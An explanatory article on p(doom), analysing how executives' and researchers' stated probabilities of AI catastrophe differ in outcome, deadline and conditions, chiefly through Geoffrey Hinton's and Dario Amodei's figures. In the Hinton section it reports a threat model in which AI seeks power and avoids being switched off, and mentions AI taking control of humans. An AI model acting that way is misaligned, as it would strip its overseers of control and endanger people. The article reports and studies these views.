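# Probabilities of AI Catastrophe Stated by Executives, Pioneers and Officials, and the Lists That Compile Them

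## What a stated probability of catastrophe contains

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to catastrophe, usually given as a percentage. Since 2023, heads of AI companies, pioneers of the field and a few government officials have given such figures, mostly in podcasts, interviews and social media posts. Wikipedia, campaign groups and newspapers compile the figures into lists, which researchers cite. The term has no agreed definition, so two people who both say "10%" may have different events, periods and assumptions in mind, and a list of percentages does not show these differences.

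According to Wikipedia, the term p(doom) "presumably" originated in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted in May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Tyler gave no estimate but asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. One reason Tyler suggested was attention-seeking, with the example of the astronomer Martin Rees, who had drawn notice by giving a probability of 0.5 in the book *Our Final Century*. In Tyler's comment, "doom" meant the end of the world from any cause, not specifically from AI.

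A p(doom) records how strongly one person believes that AI will cause a catastrophe. For years the term circulated mainly among LessWrong's users and AI researchers. It reached the press in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and two of the field's most honoured scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public. *AI's dark in-joke* (2023), from Australia's ABC News, defined p(doom) as a best guess at the likelihood that AI "ultimately turns on humanity", either of its own accord or because someone deploys it against us. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained the term again and warned that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likewise notes that there is no standard method for calculating a p(doom).

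A subjective number can still be clear about its subject. Six things settle what a stated figure means:

- the outcome, meaning what has to happen for the estimate to count as right;
- the time horizon, or the period within which it must happen;
- the conditions, meaning whatever the speaker takes as given;
- whether the speaker is reporting only their own reasoning or has also allowed for what others think;
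- the date of the estimate;
- the question and the occasion that drew it out.

### The outcome

The narrowest meaning of "doom" is extinction, the death of all humans. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* uses the word this way, to mean that a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) kills everybody in the coming decades. *List of p(doom) values*, from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI systems, uses the term more broadly for "very bad outcomes", such as an AI-made biological weapon that kills a large part of the population or a cyberattack that causes social collapse.

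Existential catastrophe lies between the two and means either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment of humans, and extinction as existential catastrophes. A death toll alone cannot show whether a catastrophe is existential, because a disaster from which people recover does not qualify however many people it kills, while a permanent takeover by AI does even if hardly anyone dies.

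The stated probability of an "AI disaster" can vary greatly depending on which outcome it refers to. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, put several questions to a panel of AI experts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert (the one in the middle when all answers are put in order) gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The panel's figure for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year was 2%.

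People who agree on the facts can also misunderstand each other. A reader of King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay on LessWrong, made up a conversation as an example. Alice and Bob both think AI will very probably take power away from humans, and neither worries much that it will kill everyone. Alice counts loss of power as doom and says 90%. Bob counts only extinction, says 5%, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice now believes that Bob thinks loss of power is unlikely, when he actually expects it and accepts it as a consequence of building AI. The two numbers obscure this far more interesting disagreement about whether losing power is acceptable.

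### The time horizon

King lists "AI kills us within 5-10 years" and "within 80-200 years" among the things people mean by p(doom), and reports that the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently means at any point in the future. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, says the term usually means extinction within about a hundred years, and jokes that the probability eventually reaches one because the universe itself will end. The deadline matters because even a very small steady risk adds up to near certainty over unlimited time.

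A list that omits time horizons shows the same "10%" for someone who means a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years and someone who means 10% within a century. If the risk is the same every year, the first estimate implies a yearly risk of about 1.05%, because the chance of getting through each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895. Over a century at that rate, the chance of getting through is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of catastrophe. The second estimate implies a yearly risk of about 0.105%, a tenth as large, and only about a 1% chance of catastrophe in the first decade.

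Assuming a constant yearly risk simplifies the calculation, but few of the people who give these figures would accept that assumption. Many expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence. Someone who expects this and gives 10% for the next ten years might give 12% for the century, rather than the 65% that a constant yearly risk implies. A reader can't convert a figure from one horizon to another without knowing how the speaker spreads the risk over time.

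A single group's answers can differ widely depending on the outcome and time horizon in question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) forecast catastrophic risks. The institute and Hadshar reported figures for two AI outcomes at three dates. The experts' figures ranged from 0.02% for the narrower outcome at the nearest date to 12%, 600 times as high, for the wider outcome at the furthest date.

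### The conditions

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that anyone builds superintelligence, and a 50% chance that it brings catastrophe if built. The overall probability of catastrophe from superintelligence is then half of 30%, or 15%. This person can truthfully say "50%" to one interviewer and "15%" to the next. The 50% measures how dangerous superintelligence would be, while the 15% also accounts for the chance that nobody builds it, and so measures how worried we should be. A listener who hears only the number cannot tell which one the speaker means.

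The multiplication leaves something out. In full, the overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, given superintelligence) × P(superintelligence) + P(catastrophe, given none) × P(no superintelligence).

The answer is 15% only if weaker AI poses no danger. If weaker AI has a 2% chance of causing catastrophe in the worlds without superintelligence, the second term adds 0.02 × 0.7, or 1.4 percentage points. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposed that people separately state the chance of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) and the chance of doom given that it arrives. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the figure into four component probabilities and call the task of estimating them daunting.

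Other conditions are easier to miss because speakers rarely state them. A speaker may assume that companies will carry on as they are, in which case the estimate is a warning about that course of action. Or the speaker may already have allowed for governments stepping in once the danger becomes plain, in which case it is a forecast. The same person's probability can differ a good deal between the two.

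### Own reasoning or final view

An independent impression is what a person would estimate from their own reasoning alone. It can take account of other people's arguments, but not of the mere fact that they hold their opinions. An all-things-considered estimate also gives weight to the views of others. *Independent impression*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, a reader of the blog Overcoming Bias, who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's.

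The forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* gives 42.22% as the result of the writer's own reasoning and 17.42% as their final view. The decimals are hard to take seriously, but the post is unusually open about the adjustment between the two numbers. The writer had earlier used a different method of adjustment, but later judged it "completely wrong" and found that it had shrunk the estimate by more than a factor of ten.

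An all-things-considered estimate already incorporates other people's estimates, so a list of twenty such estimates does not contain twenty separate judgements. Some of the agreement among them may come from people adjusting their estimates to one another's published numbers.

### The date, the question and the occasion

Opinions about AI change as the systems do, so people may no longer hold the estimates they gave years ago. An estimate for "the next ten years" also becomes outdated when the person's view has not changed. If the yearly risk is constant, someone who gave 10% in 2023 should in 2027 give about 6% for the original deadline of 2033, or 10% for a new deadline of 2037.

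Many of these figures began as answers to an unexpected question. Marcus describes a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where the icebreaker was to give your name and your p(doom). Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, declined to answer when an interviewer asked for his. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he was not very sure of any answer and thought that routinely demanding quick figures makes them look more important than they are. King thinks some people give a high figure partly to show which group they belong to. Such a figure can still be sincere, but one given during introductions deserves less weight than one someone has worked on for a month.

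A more precise question might make these probabilities clearer. Theorists often define a personal probability by the bets a person would accept, but *How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, another LessWrong post, points out that this fails here because nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end. Scoring forecasters afterwards has a similar flaw, since nobody would be left to mark down a person who had always forecast zero. The post instead imagines a genie who offers either to spin a wheel that dooms the world with probability p and saves it otherwise, or to leave the world on its present course. A person's p(doom) is the value of p at which they stop wanting the spin. This gives the number a meaning without bets, though the post acknowledges that someone must still define "doom". The number also isn't tied to any date, because the wheel settles the world's fate permanently.

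### A forecast with its terms written down

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) contrasts the habit of trading such figures with the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction. Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts is to tie them to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Waiting doesn't help with a forecast that everyone will die, so Harford turns to a project in which Tetlock takes part, where AI models forecast disasters of many sizes and the forecasts of smaller ones can be checked. Harford reports that the models put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

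The project is the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO (Harford calls it "Automatic AI Risks Outlook"). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) defines a catastrophe, for AIRO, as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and an AI catastrophe as one in which AI is the proximate cause. The headline figures are unweighted medians of answers the institute collected from four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5, on 10 September 2026. It had asked its human expert panel similar questions in May and June.

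| Deadline | AI the cause: AIRO | AI the cause: experts | Any cause: AIRO | Any cause: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

AIRO gives several deadlines, which show how the models spread the risk over time, as a single figure for 2100 would not. Taken at face value, the AI column implies that the annual risk rises and then falls, from 0.01% in the first year to an average of roughly 0.3% from 2031 to 2050 and about half that afterwards.

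The conditions are explicit too. The main forecasts assume no particular rate of AI progress. A second set assumes that AI advances faster than each model predicts, as measured six months ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of model ability. Under that assumption, the ensemble's estimate for 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%.

Harford's "under 5%" for 2050 does not match the institute's 6%, probably because the two figures come from different dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the project's own page, states that the forecasts run weekly, and Harford does not date his figure. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so a modest shift in one or two of them could move the median.

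AIRO is weakest on the fourth of the six items. Each model searches the web before it answers, so it may well read human experts' published estimates, and nobody can tell how much they influence its number. The institute argues that the models can be trusted because one of them matched superforecasters on the institute's test of forecasting skill in July 2026. That result is decent evidence that the models can forecast questions that resolve soon, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast what will happen by 2100.

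Still, written definitions help show which forecasts disagree. Extinction would meet AIRO's definition, since it would kill more than a tenth of humanity. Anyone who puts extinction by AI at 10% before 2050 therefore disagrees with the ensemble. Someone whose 10% includes AI taking control with few deaths may not, because AIRO forecasts human disempowerment as a separate question.

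## Geoffrey Hinton: one man, several figures

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist whose research since the 1980s did much to create modern neural networks, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He left Google in 2023 to retire and to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, according to *Geoffrey Hinton on the Past, Present, and Future of AI* (McAleese, 2024). Compilations list his probability of AI catastrophe as anything from 10% to "more than 50 percent". Most of these figures come from things he said, but he was answering different questions, and in one session he gave two figures for the same risk.

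### 2023: no number, then 10%

CBS published an interview with Hinton on 25 March 2023, while he still worked at Google. The interviewer, Brook Silva-Braga, asked what the chances were "of AI just wiping out humanity" and whether they could put a number on it. Hinton replied that it was between 0% and 100%, laughed, and added, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." He thought sensible people would develop AI in a way that avoided this, but he worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible".

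News outlets repeated the phrase "not inconceivable" within days, often without the question Hinton was answering. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, a forum post, points out that he had just been talking about Vladimir Putin and autonomous weapons, so he may have been thinking more of people misusing AI than of AI acting on its own. The post's author could not tell whether Hinton put the chance above 1%, or above 10%, and suspected that he might have a figure but prefer not to state it on the record. That seems a fair reading, since Hinton's answer gave a range from zero to certainty.

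He left Google in May. At a conference that month he called it "quite conceivable" that humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence, and MIT Sloan reported that he hoped countries would cooperate, since an AI takeover would be bad for all of them. He gave no percentage in either remark, but in both he was describing AI itself as the danger, whereas in the March interview he had focused on politicians.

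McAleese traces Hinton's alarm to a change of mind at the start of 2023. Hinton had spent years looking for learning methods that could work in something like a brain. On large networks, these methods never did as well as backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks on digital computers, and he began to suspect that digital networks learn better than brains. Many copies of one network can each study different material and then pool what they have learned, whereas people have to pass on knowledge in sentences. Hinton adds that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. His one example is a baby's influence over its mother, which evolved specifically. This argument is a reason to take the threat seriously, but it doesn't include a way to calculate a percentage.

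The earliest percentage that later reports credit to Hinton is 10%. NDTV mentioned it in December 2024 as an "earlier prediction", without quoting him or giving a date. It is unclear from that sentence what question he was answering or whether the 10% came with a deadline.

### Three meanings of 50% in 2024

In mid-June 2024, BNN Bloomberg ran a television interview with Hinton under the headline *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). The figure is for AI outsmarting humanity, which Hinton doesn't equate with disaster, though someone skimming the headline could easily mistake it for a p(doom) estimate. AI has also outsmarted humanity in the good future he describes, where everyone has an assistant "far smarter than us" that is content with its job, like a brilliant secretary to a dim chief executive.

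McAleese reports that on a different occasion Hinton gave another 50% estimate, this time for the chance that AI surpasses human intelligence within the next 20 years. This too is a forecast about ability, and it doesn't cover what the AI would then do.

Hinton's 50% figure for doom comes from a recorded question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. METR put the recording online on 27 June 2024. Two versions of his estimate from that session circulate. In the one McAleese quotes, Hinton calls himself "slightly depressive" and says "we haven't got a clue, so 50% is a good number". He adds that other people think we do have some clue, "and so I moderate that to 10% to 20%".

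The other, blunter version is in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the danger of superintelligence. It quotes him as thinking that the risk of "the existential threat" is "more than 50 percent". The page leaves out the rest of his answer, in which Hinton explains that because other people think the risk is lower, he doesn't give that figure. He instead offers 10 to 20% as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know", and adds that we have a good chance of surviving if we think very hard about how.

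The two versions agree on the lower figure but give different grounds for the higher one. "We haven't got a clue, so 50%" expresses ignorance. With no evidence either way on a yes-or-no question, a person might give each answer a half. The 50% figure is close to what he told CBS in 2023, since it is the midpoint of a range from 0% to 100%. But the result of splitting probability equally depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who splits it among three futures (extinction, survival under the control of AI, and survival with humans in charge) gives extinction a third.

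"More than 50 percent" is a stronger claim, because anyone who goes above half must think the evidence leans towards doom. Wikipedia's table of p(doom) values lists this version as ">50%" and labels it his independent impression. The label is right, but if Hinton meant the number in the first sense, he was expressing uncertainty more than a judgment that doom is likely.

### What it means to average with other people

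The METR session is the clearest example of the difference between an independent impression and an all-things-considered estimate. Hinton gave both figures for the same danger and explained that they differ because the second takes other people's opinions into account.

Hinton had a decent reason to adjust. Other capable researchers have considered the same question and reached lower estimates, and he cannot rule out that the mistake is his. He names his own gloomy temperament as a possible source of error, and a person who knows that they tend to expect the worst should lower their estimate somewhat. The case against adjusting is that his colleagues' estimates may be low because they find the thought unbearable, or because they have adjusted towards one another. In that case, he would adopt their errors along with their knowledge. "Everybody I know" also refers to a particular group, and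 a different scientist's acquaintances would give a different answer.

The simplest way to combine the figures is a weighted average:

final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average of the others,

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to their own view. Suppose Hinton's own estimate is 50% and the final one is 15%, the middle of his range. If he gives himself a weight of 0.1, the others must average about 11%. If he gives himself 0.2, they must average about 6%. At 0.3 they must average zero, and with any greater weight he can't reach 15% at all. So on this method Hinton gives his own judgement less than a third of the weight, however optimistic his friends are. That is a good deal of modesty from someone with his record in the field.

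He may not have used this method. His phrase "I moderate that" doesn't specify a formula, and the choice of formula affects the result. If one person says 50% and another says 1%, their ordinary average is 25.5%. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds, which are 1 to 1 for the first person and 1 to 99 for the second. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 10, or roughly 9%. The gap between the two results is wider than Hinton's whole range. Averaging the odds gives more weight to a person who is confident that nothing will happen.

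An all-things-considered estimate also depends on knowing other people's views accurately. The views Hinton considers range from that of Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and puts the risk near zero, to that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In the METR recording, Hinton gives Yudkowsky's confidence as 99.999%. *If Anyone Builds It* rejects this figure in a footnote and calls such confidence "insane". The error shows that people pick up one another's figures second-hand, but it hardly affects the result. In a simple average of ten people, replacing 99.999% with 95% lowers the average by half a percentage point.

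Hinton may state the lower figure in public because he believes it, in the sense that after hearing everyone out he would act on 10 to 20%. Or he may still believe the higher figure and find the lower one easier to defend. Some of his wording suggests the second explanation, since people say "I actually think" to introduce a belief and "I don't say that" when they are holding one back. But the reason he gives for holding back is that others disagree, which an all-things-considered estimate is supposed to take into account. He doesn't mention alarming the public or losing credibility. The first explanation therefore seems more likely, though Hinton may never have separated the two kinds of estimate as neatly as the terminology does.

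Elon Musk has said that he agrees with Hinton's number, so anyone who averages the two men's figures counts Hinton's circle of acquaintances twice.

### The same range with shorter deadlines

In December 2024, BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme asked Hinton whether his view of a possible AI apocalypse had changed. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he answered. The interviewer asked whether the odds had gone up. "If anything," Hinton said, adding that people had never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves. NDTV reported his answer as a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years, up from 10%.

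"Not really" fits the record better than "an increase". Hinton had given METR the same range six months earlier, and the bottom of that range is his old figure of 10%. He concedes a slight upward drift at most with "If anything". The thirty years come from NDTV's summary and appear in neither reply, so the deadline can be attributed to him a little less confidently than the percentage.

In his 2025 interviews, Hinton was clearer about the outcome he has in mind. The Singju Post has a transcript of his June conversation with Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. In it, Hinton separates the risks of people misusing AI, which he says are most of the risks and all of the short-term ones, from the risk of AI "getting super smart and deciding it doesn't need us". He says he talks mainly about the second because many people doubt that it is real, and that nobody knows how large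 it is. In a CBS interview reported by Fortune, he spoke about AI taking control of humans, which need not mean extinction.

At the AI for Good summit on 9 July 2025, the journalist Nicholas Thompson told Hinton that he understood from his public comments that the risk of "something catastrophic happening to humanity" was about 20% in the next 20 years, and asked if that was correct. Hinton replied, "More or less, yes," and immediately added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings" and that there is no really good way to estimate any of them (transcript in Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025).

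Hinton had earlier compared AI to a cute tiger cub that will grow up. Thompson now asks whether the odds that the tiger eats its owner are 20% in 20 years, and Hinton calls that "a good bet". A joke follows about whether the tiger will devour everyone in the room or only 20% of them. The transcript mixes up the speakers here, but Hinton is most likely correcting Thompson by saying he means a 20% chance that it devours all of us, not a 100% chance that it devours 20% of us. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, but only the first could end the species.

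In about a minute, the outcome under discussion changed from "something catastrophic" to the death of everyone, but the figure stayed at 20%. A careful estimate would have fallen, because many catastrophes leave survivors. Thompson, the interviewer, had supplied the percentage and the deadline, and Hinton agreed to them "more or less". Yet the summary that Digital Watch printed above the transcript describes Hinton as "estimating a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within the next 20 years", without mentioning Thompson's role. The longer report underneath keeps the caveat about gut feelings.

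### September and October 2026

Public interest in such figures jumped on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The next day Victoria Derbyshire interviewed Hinton on the BBC's *Newsnight*. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview that follows a Business Insider report, wrongly credits the 10% to Coxon. It reports that Hinton said 10% seemed to him a not unreasonable estimate, though nobody really knows how to arrive at a sensible one, and that it would be silly to say 1%.

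These remarks seem to clash. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is not obvious how anyone can know that 1% is wrong. Hinton would presumably answer that a person who says 1% is 99% sure that things will go well, and that nobody has enough experience with machines cleverer than ourselves to be that sure. This argument rules out confident answers at both ends, but it rules out very little in between and gives no reason to say 10% rather than 30%.

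Hinton told *Newsnight* that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years off, later 10 to 20, and that it might now be 10 years or less. According to 凤凰网, he did not explain why his estimate had shortened.

He was harsher about the whole exercise when he spoke to CNN that same month, saying, "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess." Axios quotes the remark directly after giving Hinton's own figure as 10 to 20%. Few other entries on the lists come with such a plain warning from the person who made them. He had said much the same to Thompson 14 months earlier, so he wasn't retreating under pressure.

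Later in September, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reported how Hinton thinks AI could wipe people out. Even if nobody means harm, an AI system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". A subgoal is a step towards a larger goal, as getting to the airport is a step towards getting to another continent. Hinton expects capable systems to seek more power and avoid being switched off, whatever their users ask for, because both help with almost any goal, and people might then be in the way.

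Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, attacked the figure that month on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, quotes Huang as saying that it was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton had already more or less agreed with the first point, and at least one of his predictions had been wrong. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and at AI for Good he admitted to being wrong "by about a factor of three". A similar error now would turn ten years into thirty. But the extinction figure can't have been proved wrong yet, because none of its deadlines has passed. Even if they pass without extinction, that won't prove it wrong, because a 10 to 20% chance means that extinction probably won't happen.

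Hinton replied through *The Guardian* in October that he had not been predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said nobody who heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing would get on it. A passenger who would refuse at 10% would also refuse at 20% or 50%, so the decision hardly depends on which of Hinton's figures is right, and the comparison does not help anyone choose among them. At 0.1%, many people would board if they badly needed to get somewhere. The comparison is therefore an argument against people like Huang and LeCun, who think the risk is tiny or the number baseless.

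### Did the view change, or did the questions?

If one puts the main statements side by side, with a note of who first brought up the number, they look like this:

| Date | Occasion | Who brought the number | Figure | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS | Nobody | None | AI wipes out humanity | None |
| June 2024 | METR | Hinton | 50% or more; 10–20% allowing for others' views | "The existential threat" | None stated |
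| December 2024 | BBC *Today* | Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years |
| July 2025 | AI for Good | The interviewer | 20% | "Something catastrophic", then everyone's death | 20 years |
| September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | A researcher at Anthropic | 10% | Everyone's death | 10 years |

Hinton gave the two figures that differ most in the table, more than 50% and 10 to 20%, in the same session, so a change of view cannot explain the difference. The higher figure is his own view, and the lower one takes other people's views into account. The "50-50" headline from the same month is about a different subject.

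The questions he was asked also explain the small changes since then. The 20% from July 2025 is the top of his usual range, and Thompson suggested it to him. In September 2026 he called someone else's figure of 10%, the bottom of that range, not unreasonable. A chart of these figures as Hinton's p(doom) would show a rise and then a fall by half, although his warnings became more urgent over the same period.

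The early 10% is harder to interpret. Hinton may have become slightly more worried between giving that figure and giving METR a range, or he may only have replaced a round number with a range that starts at 10%. "Not really" supports the second reading, and "if anything" supports the first. He gave no number in March 2023 but gave one later, which could reflect a new view or, just as easily, a new willingness to answer once he had left Google and interviewers kept asking.

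Hinton does say that he changed his mind about the deadline, and his other statements support this. In March 2023 he cut his forecast for general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to 20 years or less, and in the CBS interview that Fortune reported he thought it could arrive in 10 years or less. Retellings can miss this change. In September 2026 Hinton told *Newsnight* that 10 years or less was possible, but a month later Constantin still gave the figure as 10 to 20% "in the coming decades".

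Hinton ties the danger to the arrival of AI that is smarter than people, so his percentage mostly measures how likely that arrival is to go badly, and his deadline reflects when he expects it. He can therefore shorten the deadline without changing the percentage. If the yearly risk were constant instead, the shorter deadlines would imply that the danger roughly doubled between December 2024 and July 2025 and then stayed about the same. A 15% chance over 30 years is about 0.54% a year, while 20% over 20 years and 10% over 10 years are both a little over 1% a year.

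That works only if Hinton was more or less assuming that superintelligence will arrive when he gave the percentage, and he has not said clearly whether he was. McAleese summarises it as the chance "that superintelligent AI will cause human extinction", which could mean either thing. In 2024 Hinton gave an even chance that AI would surpass people within 20 years. If 10 to 20% was the risk once that happens, the overall risk over those 20 years was only 5 to 10%, leaving aside any threat from weaker AI. If 10 to 20% was the overall risk for that period, superintelligence, once built, had a 20 to 40% chance of killing everyone. On this second reading, the figure should have risen as he came to expect superintelligence sooner, yet it has stayed at 10 to 20%. Either he has been giving the conditional figure all along, or the number is, as he says, a gut feeling, and he has not adjusted it as his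 timeline changed.

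## Dario Amodei: from "10 to 25 per cent" to "25 per cent"

Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Before that he was vice president of research at OpenAI, which he left in 2020. Compilations list his probability of doom as either 10–25% or 25%. He gave the range on a podcast in October 2023 and the single figure at a conference in September 2025. As reported, he did not mention extinction or a deadline in either answer.

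### 2023: one figure for several dangers

Amodei had already given a percentage at a Fortune conference in Utah in July 2023, three months before the podcast. When the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI, Amodei replied, "My guess is that things will go really well", but gave a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*).

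It is hard to tell which dangers "this" covers. In answer to an earlier question about existential risk, Amodei had described three groups of AI dangers. The first was bias and misinformation, which already existed. The second was people doing "very bad things" with models that were better at science and engineering, perhaps within a couple of years. The third was AI that acts on its own and becomes hard to stop, with existential risk at the extreme end. He advised people not to "freak out" about that last possibility, saying it was not going to happen tomorrow. The 10 or 20% could refer to the third group alone or to all three.

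The podcast came out on 6 October. Its episode page, The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), lists the topics with timestamps. Amodei presumably gave the figure in "Probability of AI Catastrophe", a segment of just under three minutes that follows a discussion of open-source models and comes before "Misuse of AI" and his "optimistic outlook". A separate 35-second segment, "Will AI destroy humanity?", comes almost 40 minutes earlier.

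Amodei put the risk of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. IBTimes UK reports a part of his answer that shorter retellings omit, in which he considered the risk of something going wrong with the model itself alongside the risk of "people or organisations or nation states misusing the model", or of AI causing conflict among them. The range therefore appears to cover misuse and conflict as well as loss of control.

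Amodei's figure is therefore weak evidence of how likely he thought AI was to escape human control. Suppose he gave loss of control a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and misuse and conflict together about 17%. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.83, or about 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of catastrophe, the top of his range. Swapping the two numbers gives the same result, so people who disagree about which risk is greater could still agree on his figure.

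He also said there was a 75 to 90% chance that "this technology is developed and everything goes fine". He thought AI might cure cancer, lengthen lives and solve problems such as mental illness if people could avoid the downsides.

The two ranges add up to 100%, 10 with 90 and 25 with 75, so they leave no room for a future in which nobody builds the technology. Amodei was in effect assuming it would be built, which makes the 10 to 25% a conditional probability, although he did not call it one. Someone who thinks AI may well stall would have to scale it down before comparing it with an overall estimate.

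### 2025: "I really hate that term"

On 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the head of the news company Axios, spoke with Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark at Axios' AI summit in Washington and asked Amodei for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he answered, "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He also thinks being realistic about the dangers is key to a good outcome, according to the report. The report gives no time horizon, and the quoted answer does not show whether he was again counting misuse.

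His three answers divide up the future in slightly different ways:

| Date | Bad outcome | Chance | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | "this will go wrong" | 10% or 20% | "things will go really well" |
| October 2023 | "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% | "everything goes fine" |
| September 2025 | "really, really badly" | 25% | "really, really well" |

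The October outcome sounds more severe than the July one, so it should be less likely, yet the top of the range went up. By 2025 the good outcome had improved from "fine" to "really, really well", yet its probability was no lower than the bottom of the old range. Taken literally, the 2025 answer also rules out a mediocre future, such as one in which many people lose their jobs to AI and it cures a few diseases, which Amodei surely thinks is possible. He seems to be expressing a rough balance of hope and fear, about three to one, and the percentages shouldn't be read as much more precise than that.

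It is harder to tell whether he had become more worried since 2023. If his best guess then was the middle of the old range, 17.5%, then 25% is a clear increase. But 25% was already the top of that range, and when he had to give one number on stage, he may have chosen the one he thought people should plan for. Axios did not treat it as a change, and reported that Amodei had been "on the record" with a figure of 25% before, though he had given it only as the top of a range.

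### How both answers became extinction

The same Axios report defines p(doom) as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". That definition is the reporter's. A post on X accompanying the video clip instead described VandeHei's question as asking how likely it was that AI "ends in disaster".

Amodei's words fit the second description better than the first. A war with AI weapons that killed hundreds of millions of people, or a permanent worldwide dictatorship, would be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, but humanity would survive. His phrases also cover extinction, so if he was consistent, his probability of extinction was at most 25%. If he thought one in five such disasters would kill everyone, for example, it would be 5%.

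Retellings had dropped the distinction within weeks of the podcast. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023), from a conservative American site, opened by saying that Amodei had warned of a "one-in-four chance of wiping out humanity". Its next paragraph gave the actual quotation, which included a range and referred to civilisation. The opening had made the outcome worse and removed the lower end of the range. IBTimes UK put the words "destroying the world" in quotation marks, but none of the remarks it quoted contains them. It also carried a complaint from ControlAI, a campaign group, that firms which thought their products might "kill you all" were making the decisions on regulation.

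A new context can also change the meaning of an exact quotation. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quotes the 2023 phrase in full to introduce a podcast episode about doomsday, though it adds that even by Amodei's estimate the most likely future is a more boring one.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a worldwide halt before AI reaches superintelligence in their report *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. They quote Amodei correctly, but as evidence that company leaders share a concern about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Their next section opens by calling a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. But Amodei's range also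 includes disasters caused by people misusing AI or going to war over it, and they say earlier in the report that humanity could probably survive those. So by their own account, part of his range concerns neither misaligned AI nor extinction.

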